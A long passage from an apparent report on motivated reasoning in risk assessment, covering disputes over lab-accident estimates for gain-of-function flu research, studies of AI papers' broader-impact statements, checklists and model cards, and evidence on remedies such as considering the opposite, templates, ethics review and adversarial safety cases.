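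Fouchier made a statistical error when he took zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to mean a rate below one per 2,044. Even if the true rate were one per 2,044, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no infections in that time. For a rare event that hasn't happened yet, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the rate at three divided by the number of years observed. That gives 0.15% per laboratory-year, not far below the critics' 0.2%.

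Even 0.15% is probably too low for an upper limit, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels of containment and many that never handled viruses. If only a quarter of those laboratory-years were relevant, the limit would be about 0.6%. Fouchier acknowledged part of this problem, writing that the figures would underestimate infections at his level of containment, but he still presented his result as a maximum.

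He also pointed out that a decade of similar research in just over a handful of laboratories had produced no recorded infections. If that means seven laboratories working for ten years each, the critics' rate of 0.2% would still give an 87% chance of no infections, while Fouchier's rate would make a clean record almost certain. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.15, so the record hardly helps us choose between the two rates.

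Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, write that scientists think a flu strain that began spreading worldwide in 1977 came from a laboratory accident. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened in 1977, and that laboratories had much weaker containment then.

The reasoning behind an estimate can also be wrong, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is badly flawed and that the true risk is the critics' lowest figure, 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

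### What the calculations leave out

All three calculations cover accidents only, although someone could steal a virus or recreate it from a published paper. *Gain-of-Function Research* notes that experts have long thought such risks especially hard to estimate, because nobody can predict what a malicious person will do. That is an innocent reason for leaving them out, but it still makes the total too low. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, argued that deliberate acts deserve as much attention as accidents. ("Gain of function" here means giving a microbe new or stronger abilities.)

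The two sides also disagreed about what to compare the research with. Fouchier compared it with nature, which had produced a flu pandemic about every 30 years, and said that the next one was far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. Even if that is true, laboratory work adds to the natural risk, so the comparison supports the research only if the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. Lipsitch and Galvani compared the research with safer ways of studying flu, which they thought would also be more useful. If they were right, even a small risk from the research would be hard to justify.

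### Does the gap show bias?

The two estimates differ by a factor of 40 million, but both could in principle be right. Lipsitch and Inglesby used average figures for American laboratories, while Fouchier described one Dutch laboratory with unusual precautions. His laboratory would have to be millions of times safer than the average, which would be extraordinary, and he didn't have the evidence to show that it was.

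All eight of Fouchier's changes lowered the estimate, as we would expect from motivated reasoning. He declared that he worked in this field, had funding for it and held a related patent. But he was replying to critics who had left out his safeguards, so most of his corrections were bound to lower the estimate. He also knew those safeguards better than they did. Still, knowing that a laboratory quarantines its staff isn't enough to show that quarantine makes spread 100 times less likely.

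He called several of his figures conservative, meaning that the true risk was probably lower. That word doesn't suit an estimate built from a series of guesses, which is a reliable maximum only if every figure in it is one, or if figures that are too high offset any that are too low.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also accused Fouchier of changing his story. In 2011 he had called the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but in 2015 he argued that it was unlikely to spread well between people. To the critics, the later claims seemed designed to make the experiments look safer. But the earlier claim may have been the exaggerated one, since a scientist announcing a discovery has reason to make it sound important. Or he may have changed his mind as he learned more.

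Fouchier's critics had a better argument that he was inconsistent, because he lowered his estimate of the risk without lowering his estimate of the benefits in the same way. His team had studied ferrets because flu in ferrets was supposed to show what might happen in people. If a virus's success in ferrets is a poor guide to what it would do in people, the research is less dangerous but also less useful. Suppose only a quarter of the altered viruses would be dangerous to humans. The risk would fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the results to pick out threatening viruses would be wrong three times out of four. Fouchier did say that ferrets were still useful for basic research, provided that scientists checked the results before applying them to humans.

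Fouchier's critics also had opinions to defend. Before the government had commissioned any assessment, Lipsitch and Galvani predicted that one would find the risks unjustifiable. Klotz wanted an indefinite pause. Some of their choices favoured their case. For example, Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure assumes the worst case for the chance of spread, the share of people infected and the death rate. Klotz assumed that 30 laboratories were doing the research, which Fouchier said was several times too many. But this affects only Klotz's worldwide total, not the figure of 14 deaths per laboratory.

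Lipsitch and Inglesby listed five reasons why their estimate might be too high, including better laboratories, vaccines and drugs, and three why it might be too low. They also wanted people without a personal stake to direct the official assessment. Neither step proves that their numbers were right, but someone who only wanted to argue that the risk was high would have had little reason to publish reasons why it might be lower.

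Fouchier also conceded in April that his factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines weren't available for some of the viruses, and that safety measures couldn't stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. But he continued to defend his figure for spread, the most important one.

The dispute is better evidence of weak arithmetic than of anyone's motives. Fouchier's two factors of 100 lack adequate support, whether he chose them out of hope, honest confidence or haste. Researchers could test for bias by asking virologists to rate identical safeguards at a laboratory whose research they support and at one whose research they oppose.

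### Later estimates

The US government commissioned Gryphon Scientific to assess the research, and the company produced a report of more than 1,000 pages. According to Undark, the report estimated that someone at an American flu or coronavirus laboratory would catch an infection every 3 to 8.5 years, and that about 1 in 250 such infections would lead to a pandemic. Together these figures imply an accidental pandemic about once every 750 to 2,100 years.

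Those estimates rest partly on a guess. Gryphon knew of no infections at about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but suspected that some had gone unreported, so one of its calculations assumed three. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, used that assumption to work out the risk from altered bird flu:

- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% per laboratory-year.
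- Gryphon's figures suggested that infections were only 0.03 times as likely in more secure laboratories, which gives 0.0045%.
- If 0.4% of infections led to a pandemic, the chance of one would be about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year.

This result is roughly 560 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest, so if it were correct, both sides would have been far off. But the 0.4% was for ordinary seasonal flu, and Klotz thought it could be 50 times too low because Gryphon had included an unnecessary step. Correcting for that would raise the result to about 1 in 110,000, much closer to the critics' estimates.

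In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz (2019) argued that new data warranted a new calculation. In another recent analysis, described in Undark, Klotz put the chance that laboratories like Fouchier's would start a pandemic within five years at 2.37%. The decimal places in that figure mean little, because earlier estimates had differed by factors of thousands.

### Can anyone calculate this risk reliably?

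Fouchier himself had doubts about calculating the risk. When Lipsitch presented his calculations at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier answered, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense," as Rozell reports. Fouchier published his own calculations a month later.

Rozell concluded that a definitive calculation wasn't possible, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence as well as about the figures. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who advised the government on the process, told Undark that Gryphon had done a conscientious job but that outsiders could hardly check such a long and complex report. Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote it, agreed that it was too complex. He said the report discussed absolute risk only briefly, mostly to explain why estimating it was a bad idea.

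Gryphon mainly compared experiments with one another, which can work even when nobody knows how often people make mistakes. If two experiments would cause the same number of accidents but an infection from the first is ten times more likely to spread, the first is ten times riskier whether accidents happen once a year or once a century. A funder could use this comparison to choose between the experiments, but not to decide whether the safer one is safe enough.

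Klotz disagrees that there is too little data for an absolute figure, and argues that even a low probability would be worrying when so many people could die. That argument is stronger than the 2.37% estimate, since a decision to stop may require only that the risk is above some limit. But it doesn't settle the dispute with Fouchier, because his estimate is below almost any limit one might choose.

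Better data could narrow the gap. Casagrande's team has been watching people at work to measure how often they spill things or forget to wash their hands, which should improve estimates of how often workers become infected. But Casagrande doubts that such studies can measure the worst mistakes, such as when someone travels after being told to stay at home because of a possible exposure. One of Fouchier's two factors of 100 depends on everyone following that instruction.

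## What authors of AI papers say about harm

Few scientists have to defend a risk estimate in print, as Fouchier did. Most need only write a paragraph or tick a box, and AI conferences have collected thousands of these short responses since 2020.

In an earlier British trial, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) asked scientists applying for funding for research on nanomaterials and carbon capture to submit a "risk register" listing "any potential environmental, health, societal, or other impacts" and any ethical concerns. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that most applicants listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society.

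The applicants wanted funding, so they had a reason to make their projects look safe. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, give a more innocent explanation: applicants stuck to risks they could identify and manage with reasonable certainty. In interviews, applicants said that they didn't know which methods to use and felt "out of their depth". Both explanations predict the same risk register, with entries about precautions such as gloves and fume cupboards.

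The applicants who considered wider effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines, who may have helped them notice more of these effects. But according to an EPSRC workshop summary (2010), another research council had offered money for good social science within the projects, so some applicants may have included social scientists partly to get this funding.

### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

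In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. It dropped the requirement a year later. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the sections from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their mean length was 169 words, and the shortest consisted only of the words "Not applicable".

In about 10% of the papers, researchers opted out in this way, which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. The exact share depends on how one judges 74 statements that Ashurst and colleagues couldn't clearly classify. It would be 7% if none of them counted as opting out and 11% if all of them did.

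The opt-out rate was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications. We would expect this gap if authors opted out because their work had no obvious use. It fits less well with authors avoiding the subject of harm, since people who build applications usually have more harm to avoid mentioning. Authors in industry also didn't opt out more often than academics (7% against 11%), although the industry figure rests on only eight papers.

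Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see whether authors emphasised the positive. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation".

They call this word count a crude proxy. It misses serious harms described without a synonym of "negative", such as "Criminals could use our method to empty people's bank accounts". The negative count also includes some benefits, such as "Our method reduces negative effects on patients". The conference had asked for "both positive and negative outcomes", so an author who repeated that phrase added a word to each count without describing any outcome.

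The word counts are weak evidence that authors emphasised benefits. Even a perfect count couldn't show whether they were wrong to do so, because there is no correct count to compare it with. If a method for speeding up hospital scans does far more good than harm, an accurate statement about it should be mostly positive.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors described only benefits. Others denied that there was any problem, including one who wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Some described the benefits at length and then added a short caveat. One team ended by saying that any reinforcement learning method (a way of training AI through rewards) might have military uses and that theirs was "no exception". That is equally true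 of thousands of other papers, so a reader learns almost nothing about this one.

In 27 of the 300 statements, authors suggested that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. Others argued that they had only improved an existing tool, so their work was unlikely to make misuse easier. That argument relies on a judgement about what would happen without the work, and such judgements are one way bias can enter a risk estimate.

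The claim that a single paper changes little can be true of every paper and still mislead. If 20 papers in a row each cut the cost of faking someone's voice by 10%, each author can fairly say that her own paper changed little, but together the papers cut the cost by 88%.

Nanayakkara and colleagues didn't report how many authors mentioned no harms. They counted the statements that discussed each topic, but those counts include both warnings and promises. For example, 58 statements discussed privacy, and in some of them the authors said their method would protect it.

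### Leaving the harm to someone else

In 2021 NeurIPS made the discussion optional and asked authors to focus on negative effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found that 768 papers, about a third of the total, included such a discussion. They then read a random sample of 231 statements.

Despite the new instructions, authors discussed benefits in 84 of the 231 statements, nearly always alongside harms. The conference had also asked how they might reduce any harm they identified. Only 26 statements included a proposal, and authors had already put one into practice in just five.

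Authors often attributed the harm to something outside their own work. In 33 statements they wrote about malicious users, and in 41 about people using the method in ways or settings it wasn't meant for. Liu and colleagues also noticed that authors tended to assign responsibility to one of three groups.

| Who should deal with the harm | What authors wrote | What the researcher with the writing-style method could write |
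|---|---|---|
| People who use the method | Practitioners should take care | Companies should check who their customers are |
| The whole subfield | All methods of this type have the same problem | Any text generator can help fraudsters |
| Future researchers | The problem needs further study | Someone should build a detector |

It can be reasonable for a researcher to leave a harm for others to deal with. A company that sells a writing-style method will know more about its customers than the researcher does. But if she and the company each rely on the other to check for dangers, nobody checks. An author who passes the problem on may still have judged the danger correctly and then ignored the harm she admitted.

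People with no stake in a paper sometimes reasoned in the same way. Liu and colleagues read 96 reviews by ethics reviewers, whom NeurIPS had appointed to look at papers that other reviewers had flagged. In 14 of these reviews, the reviewer said that the problem belonged to a wider field of research, and some reviewers gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. So an author can find the argument convincing without being biased in favour of her own work. However, the reviewers may have shared the field's habits, and some of them still asked for a fuller discussion.

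### Yes, no and not applicable

Many conferences now use checklists. Those from the 2025 meeting of EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, are public. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 1,809 of them from the main part of the conference. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential risks of their work, and in 53% of cases they didn't report having done so.

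The 53% figure appears to combine two different answers, although Jinnath and Zhao describe the authors it covers as dismissing the risks. Authors could tick "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The analysis reports 223 "no" answers to this question, about 12% of the checklists. If the 53% covers everyone who didn't tick "yes", then roughly three-quarters of them ticked "not applicable". The rules didn't require authors to explain that answer, so readers can't tell whether an author ticked it because the paper proved an abstract theorem or just to finish the form.

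Authors who answered "no" were supposed to give a reason. Across the whole checklist, Jinnath and Zhao judged 44.9% of these reasons inadequate because they were blank or no more than ten words long. They call such answers "poor or bad-faith", but concede that ten words can be adequate. "We prove a theorem about sorting lists", for example, would be a fair reason for not discussing fraud, while a longer answer could still be evasive.

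In 281 checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a follow-up that made sense only if the first answer was "yes". The abstract gives a much lower rate of contradictions, 6%. Authors gain nothing by contradicting themselves, so these mistakes suggest haste more than wishful thinking.

Authors who cared only about appearances would probably have ticked "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Some authors may have ticked "yes" for appearances, since Jinnath and Zhao found "yes" answers that pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical matters. The share of papers that discuss risks to other people may therefore be lower than the share that ticked "yes".

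The NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether authors discuss both positive and negative effects on society, and a "no" can also be more informative than a "yes". *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes AI agents that design and test changes to a search system at Meta, where all three authors work. In the checklist at the end of the paper, they answered "no" to this question. They explained that they had covered benefits such as higher productivity but had not yet discussed the risks in comparable detail. The risks they named as missing included unsafe changes to the system, greater use of computing power and unequal effects on different users.

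The checklist thus provides a second record, which is usually missing in this field. It shows that the authors had thought of the risks they left out of the main text. They may have run out of time or found the risks less interesting than the results, but they didn't hide them.

In the same checklist, Li and colleagues answered "not applicable" to a question about safeguards, because they weren't releasing any data or models. Their answer was correct, but the question covers only the release of risky material, and the risks they had named arise when a company runs the agents itself. Elsewhere in the paper they describe some controls, such as an engineer's review of the final model.

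It would be even easier for the researcher with the writing-style method to paste in ICML's ready-made sentence. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many authors use it. A count would be hard to interpret, because someone who has built a tool for impersonation can use the sentence as easily as someone who has proved a theorem about sorting.

The organisers of ICML 2025 asked authors, in *Publication Ethics*, to make "a reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their work. Authors need not fully address risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". This limit is sensible, because nobody could list every use of a faster way to multiply matrices. But the author is the first to decide what counts as speculative. A researcher who develops a method for imitating people's emails could tell herself that it is a general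 tool for writing, even though an outsider would probably say that fraud is a foreseeable use.

### Developers' lists and harms in the news

Outside conferences, developers often describe a model's risks in a "model card", a short document that they publish with it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template's wording in place. Only 9,668 cards, 2% of the total, listed any risks.

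Rao and colleagues compared these risks with 967 risks described by researchers and with 869 incidents from a database of news reports.

| Type of risk or harm | Share of developers' lists | Share of researchers' lists | Share of incidents in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
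| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of the risks they listed, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37%, compared with 24%). They seldom mentioned misuse, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Misuse of this kind is the harm the writing-style method is most likely to cause.

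These figures are shares of a list rather than estimates of risk, so the gap doesn't necessarily show underweighting. Suppose a developer lists one risk of misuse and 24 technical faults. Misuse makes up only 4% of her list, but she has warned about it as clearly as someone who lists nothing else. Copying also distorts the shares, because Rao and colleagues counted a warning again each time it appeared on another card. News reports are an imperfect standard because journalists are more likely to report that criminals used a fake video to steal someone's savings than that workers are slowly losing a skill.

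The models also differ, since most of the cards describe language models, while some of the frauds in the news involved fake videos. Someone who publishes a model for sorting film reviews has little reason to mention scams.

Developers' attachment to their models might explain why they wrote so little about misuse, but it doesn't explain the other figures very well. The researchers had no stake in any one model, yet they too gave misuse and misinformation a smaller share than the news did, and they gave misinformation a smaller share than the developers did. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups find such harms hard to foresee because they depend on what other people decide to do. Developers also gave discrimination a larger share of their lists than it has of incidents, which is odd if they mainly wanted to make their models look good. But it is widely known that language models can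 be prejudiced, so admitting it does developers little harm.

### Researchers who study AI's harms

In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) argue that people who work on making AI fair or ethical often overlook harm in their own papers because they assume that the work can only do good. At the time, the field's own conferences did not explicitly require papers to discuss adverse effects, although its members had helped persuade other conferences to require this.

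Such work can do harm. Olteanu and colleagues discuss how a fairness test can make a bad technology look respectable. For example, a camera system that is supposed to detect criminals from their faces may pass the test if it is wrong equally often for every ethnic group, and police forces may then be more willing to buy it. Labelling violent or abusive posts for research may also distress the people who do it, and if the paper recommends the method, other researchers will ask more people to do the same.

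Olteanu and colleagues present an argument, not a survey, so they give no figure for how often such papers leave out harms. If they are right, the cause could be a moral motive like the kind Cusimano and Lombrozo studied. Someone who chose her career to prevent harm may find it especially hard to believe that she is causing it. A simpler possibility is that nobody had asked these researchers to write about harms.

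One paper follows its own advice by ending with a statement about the harm its proposal could do. The statement includes the risk that too many requirements might overwhelm researchers and put them off thinking about adverse effects at all.

### Why the statements are so thin

Lack of time explains a good deal. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2020. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half spent less than one. Haste could also make a statement too positive without any bias, because an author has usually described the benefits in her introduction already and can copy them, but would have to think up the harms from scratch.

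Authors also had little to gain from a careful statement. NeurIPS had said that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of this section, but that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, and Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Although so few papers were affected, an author who expected their work to be used for fraud might still have thought it safer not to say so, and that omission would be deliberate rather than a result of bias.

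The instructions also affected what authors wrote. Prunkl and colleagues note that research funders often use "broader impact" to mean benefits to the public, so some authors may have misunderstood the question. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) describe a conference on new musical instruments that required an ethics statement on matters such as funding, conflicts of interest and consent. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, 49 had the statement, but few statements went much beyond the topics given. At another music conference, where the statement was optional, only 37 of 133 papers had one.

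The difference between theory and applied papers suggests that much of the opting out in 2020 was due to a lack of clear applications. That can't explain why papers about generating faces or voices left out harms.

Barnett and colleagues also made one of the few comparisons that bear on commercial interests. Of 25 prominent papers on AI-generated music, 20 had at least one author from industry. Only two of these papers mentioned possible copyright infringement. At the conference with the optional page, authors raised it in 13 of the 29 statements (45%) that discussed ethical implications. Barnett and colleagues think that companies may be wary of even acknowledging the problem.

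That comparison is between a share of papers and a share of statements. Among all the papers, the figures are almost the same, at 8% of the prominent ones (two of 25) and 10% of those at the conference (13 of 133). Among the statements alone, a gap remains, because only 13 of the prominent papers had one and two of those (15%) mentioned infringement. But with so few statements, the gap could be due to chance. If companies did avoid the subject, the reason may have been legal advice rather than wishful thinking.

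Some authors with a large stake wrote a great deal about harm. The longest NeurIPS statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of today's chatbots. The paper discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and won a best paper award. Barnett and colleagues praise a 1,576-word statement in one of the music papers, whose authors wrote that they were "certain" such models could plagiarise. These authors could clearly see harm in their own work, though a long statement can still contain poor estimates. OpenAI's team also included people whose main contribution to the paper was the analysis of harm, an advantage that the researcher lacks.

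Prunkl and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a possible cause, but neither they nor anyone else mentioned in this section tested it. The studies of conference papers all examine what authors wrote about their own work. They mostly have no list of harms for the same paper by a similar researcher with no stake in it, and no record of what the authors privately believed. The ethics reviews come closest to such a list, but they cover only papers that someone had already flagged, and the reviewers had a different task.

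A better test would be to take 200 papers and ask two people to write about the harms of each one, an author and a researcher from the same field who had no part in it. Both would have the same instructions and an afternoon to write, and both would know that the conference would never see their answers. If the authors still listed fewer or milder harms, haste, poor guidance and fear of rejection could not be the main reasons. The difference could still come from the authors' better knowledge of their methods or from self-selection, so the experimenters would also need to let the second group question the authors and to find out what the authors had believed before they started the research.

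## Ways to correct an author's assessment of harm

Remedies for an author's overly optimistic assessment of harm can change how she thinks, what she gains or loses by what she writes, or who does the assessing. Researchers have tested all three kinds, but seldom on people judging the harm of their own work, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

### Considering the opposite

The easiest remedy is to warn authors that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, but a warning alone may not change their assessments. If the researcher with the writing-style method read one before writing her paragraph, she would probably agree with it and think of her colleagues, since people see bias more readily in others. The warning also wouldn't tell her what to do, and if she already believed she was being fair, she would have no reason to change anything.

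Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible when judging new evidence on a social issue. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The more specific instruction corrected more of the bias, and it also did better in a second experiment, in which people tested their impressions of someone's personality. Simply giving people materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious helped too.

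The researcher called her colleague's test contrived after the emails fooled half the department. She could use this method to ask herself whether she would have said the same if they had fooled nobody.

The technique hasn't always worked since. In a later preregistered experiment, people in the control group preferred to read information they agreed with and judged it more favourably. Neither considering the opposite nor a lesson about bias clearly reduced either tendency. Telling people about social norms made them less selective in what they read, but none of the three interventions significantly changed how people judged the evidence, which is the step at which the researcher dismissed her colleague's test.

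The results are somewhat better for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported that a number affected experts less if they first listed arguments against it. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment in which people rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but made no clear difference to their rating of its service. The drop was statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

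It is also unclear why the technique works. According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who consider an alternative may just split the difference, or become less certain and move toward the middle. That would help an author whose estimate is far too low, but it would hurt one whose estimate was right. If she correctly estimates a risk at 0.1% and imagining the opposite moves her to 5%, her new estimate is 50 times too high. It seems safer to apply the technique to how she judges evidence than to her final estimate.

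### Training and past cases

Training can do more than a warning because people get to practise. In 2019 Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested a single training session on 290 graduate students, who also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students did the case before or after the training, depending on their course timetables, and didn't know that the two were connected. Those who trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which fitted their initial hypothesis.

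That result is encouraging because the case involved a real kind of risk and nobody reminded the students about bias, although they had not built the shuttle themselves. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) describes a workshop for students and practising software designers. Confirmation bias was the only bias the workshop did not significantly reduce. The practitioners were more biased than the students, and attachment to an existing design seemed to be a strong factor. The workshop also taught participants to discuss risks, but they did not do so significantly more often afterwards.

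The two studies used different training and measures, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. Still, the researcher has a three-year-old method to defend, which makes her more like the practitioners than like students with a new case.

Training about a specific error may also work better than training about bias in general. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that awareness training made people less likely to keep believing a study after they learned that the experimenters had invented it. The participants knew that the evidence was worthless, but an author judging future harm can't be certain of that about the evidence they have.

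Another way to change an author's thinking is to have her start from what happened in similar cases. The best-known evidence concerns deadlines. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. In a later experiment, recalling past projects eliminated the optimism only when students also had to connect those projects to the current one.

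An author assessing a laboratory's risk can start from the accident rate in similar laboratories and justify every adjustment. Fouchier started from such records but then divided by several figures he had partly guessed, so a base rate constrains an author only if she needs evidence to depart from it. She also chooses which cases count as similar, and that choice can be biased too. A new kind of AI system may have no record at all, in which case the absence of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because the system has been in use for so little time.

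### A template for authors

Many authors have no method for thinking about harm. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) designed a template for this with the help of 25 researchers with industry experience and 16 specialists in impact assessment. Its 16 questions cover who might use the work or be affected by it, with separate questions about harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. Authors also rate how likely and how large each harm is, and say what they will do about it.

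Fifteen research interns at a technology company tried the template on their own projects. They spent 81 minutes on average, and at least 25. Their answers averaged about 800 words, nearly five times the length of a typical NeurIPS statement in 2020, although the template also asks for a description of the project and its benefits. One intern had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but found some unintended consequences while filling in the template and planned to change the design.

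All 15 said they would recommend the template to others, but eight would not commit to using it again and seven weren't satisfied with its length. They also rated it less helpful for preparing safeguards than for finding harms.

These are the interns' own opinions. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group, and they didn't analyse the content of the answers because that would have revealed unpublished projects. The study therefore shows that people say a template helps them think of more harms, but not whether they judge those harms accurately. A template should help most when an author has overlooked something, since an author who wants the risk to be low can still write "unlikely" in all 16 boxes.

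### Rewards for accuracy, and fear of speaking up

Paying participants for correct answers didn't help in *Reducing the causal illusion*, where they judged whether a treatment caused recovery. People often see a connection that isn't there, and the offer of money made no difference whether it came at the start or just before the judgement. Perhaps the participants were already trying to be right and didn't know how. Paying a researcher for an accurate assessment of harm would also be awkward, because nobody could tell whether she was right until several years had shown whether criminals used her method.

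Removing the penalty for raising concerns may be more useful. Some of the industry researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed had thought of a harm and kept quiet. A junior researcher working on face-swapping worried about misuse, especially by users under 18, but didn't want to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics staff had made people reluctant to raise problems. Several thought that product teams should deal with any harm because researchers can't control how a company uses their work.

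A confidential way to report the worry might have helped the junior researcher, if the report reached someone with the power to delay the release. A warning or a template would not have helped, because the researcher's judgement was already sound.

### Who is asking, and when

People also think differently when they expect to explain themselves. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that this expectation improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before committing to a view, people need to know they will have to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be more interested in how they reached their answer than in whether it was right. Above all, people shouldn't know what the audience thinks.

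People who know their audience's views tend to say what it wants to hear. If they have already committed themselves, they also tend to look for arguments that they were right. Kunda reported the same point about timing from earlier experiments. Both conditions roughly hold when conferences ask for impact statements, because the researcher has finished the work and can guess that reviewers would prefer a method with no serious problems. These findings suggest asking researchers about harm when a project starts, and asking how they estimated it as well as what the estimate is.

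### Declaring an interest

Journals and conferences usually respond to conflicts of interest by making authors disclose them. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed how disclosure could backfire. In their experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely.

| What the adviser earned money for | Did the other person know? | Average value the adviser suggested |
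|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | – | About $16 |
| High guesses | No | About $20 |
| High guesses | Yes | About $24 |

Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. They may have felt that the warning made the other person responsible for judging the advice, or they may have expected people to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. People did discount it, but not by enough, and they made the largest errors when they knew about the conflict.

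The effect did not appear in a 2013 experiment by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. The jar experiment is also unusually simple, because the adviser gives one number and never meets the person again. An author, by contrast, may damage her reputation by exaggerating in print.

Disclosure is still useful, and nobody could have done the studies of calcium-channel blockers and varenicline without it. But a reader who sees a declared interest knows that an estimate may be too low but not by how much, so she can't use the disclosure to correct it. Disclosure is most useful to an editor, who can find someone else to do the assessment.

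### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University introduced an Ethics and Society Review in 2020 for proposals to some of its research funds. Researchers describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the project receives funding only after completing the review. The review meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions because it comes early and the panel asks about the researchers' plans.

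Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel had handled 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

Those are good figures for a new administrative requirement, but they come from researchers who had just received funding through the process. No similar group of projects went without review, so we can't tell how many harms the panel prevented. Early reviewers also have less information about a project. When the researcher applied for funding three years ago, she couldn't have said how many emails her method would need.

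### Letting people take sides

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls writing one "an example of motivated reasoning", because a developer sets out to show that its system is safe. The paper proposes accepting this motivation and having other people argue the opposite, as a prosecutor does in court.

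Their plan has several rounds. The team first attacks its own argument, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues from elsewhere in the company then look for gaps, followed by outsiders such as independent researchers or government agencies. After each round, the team answers the objections or records them as remaining doubts. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found the system could launch by accident. Someone involved said it helped that the reviewers weren't inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

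A challenger who argues against the developer's risk assessment helps mainly by finding specific faults that the developer then has to fix, and these are worth finding whatever her motives. Advocates of this approach expect the two sides' biases to cancel out, or at least largely correct each other, but that depends on how strong each bias is. Suppose the true risk is 2%, the developer argues for 1% and the challenger for 30%. A judge who splits the difference, which is a bad rule, gets 15.5%, much further from the truth than the developer's estimate.

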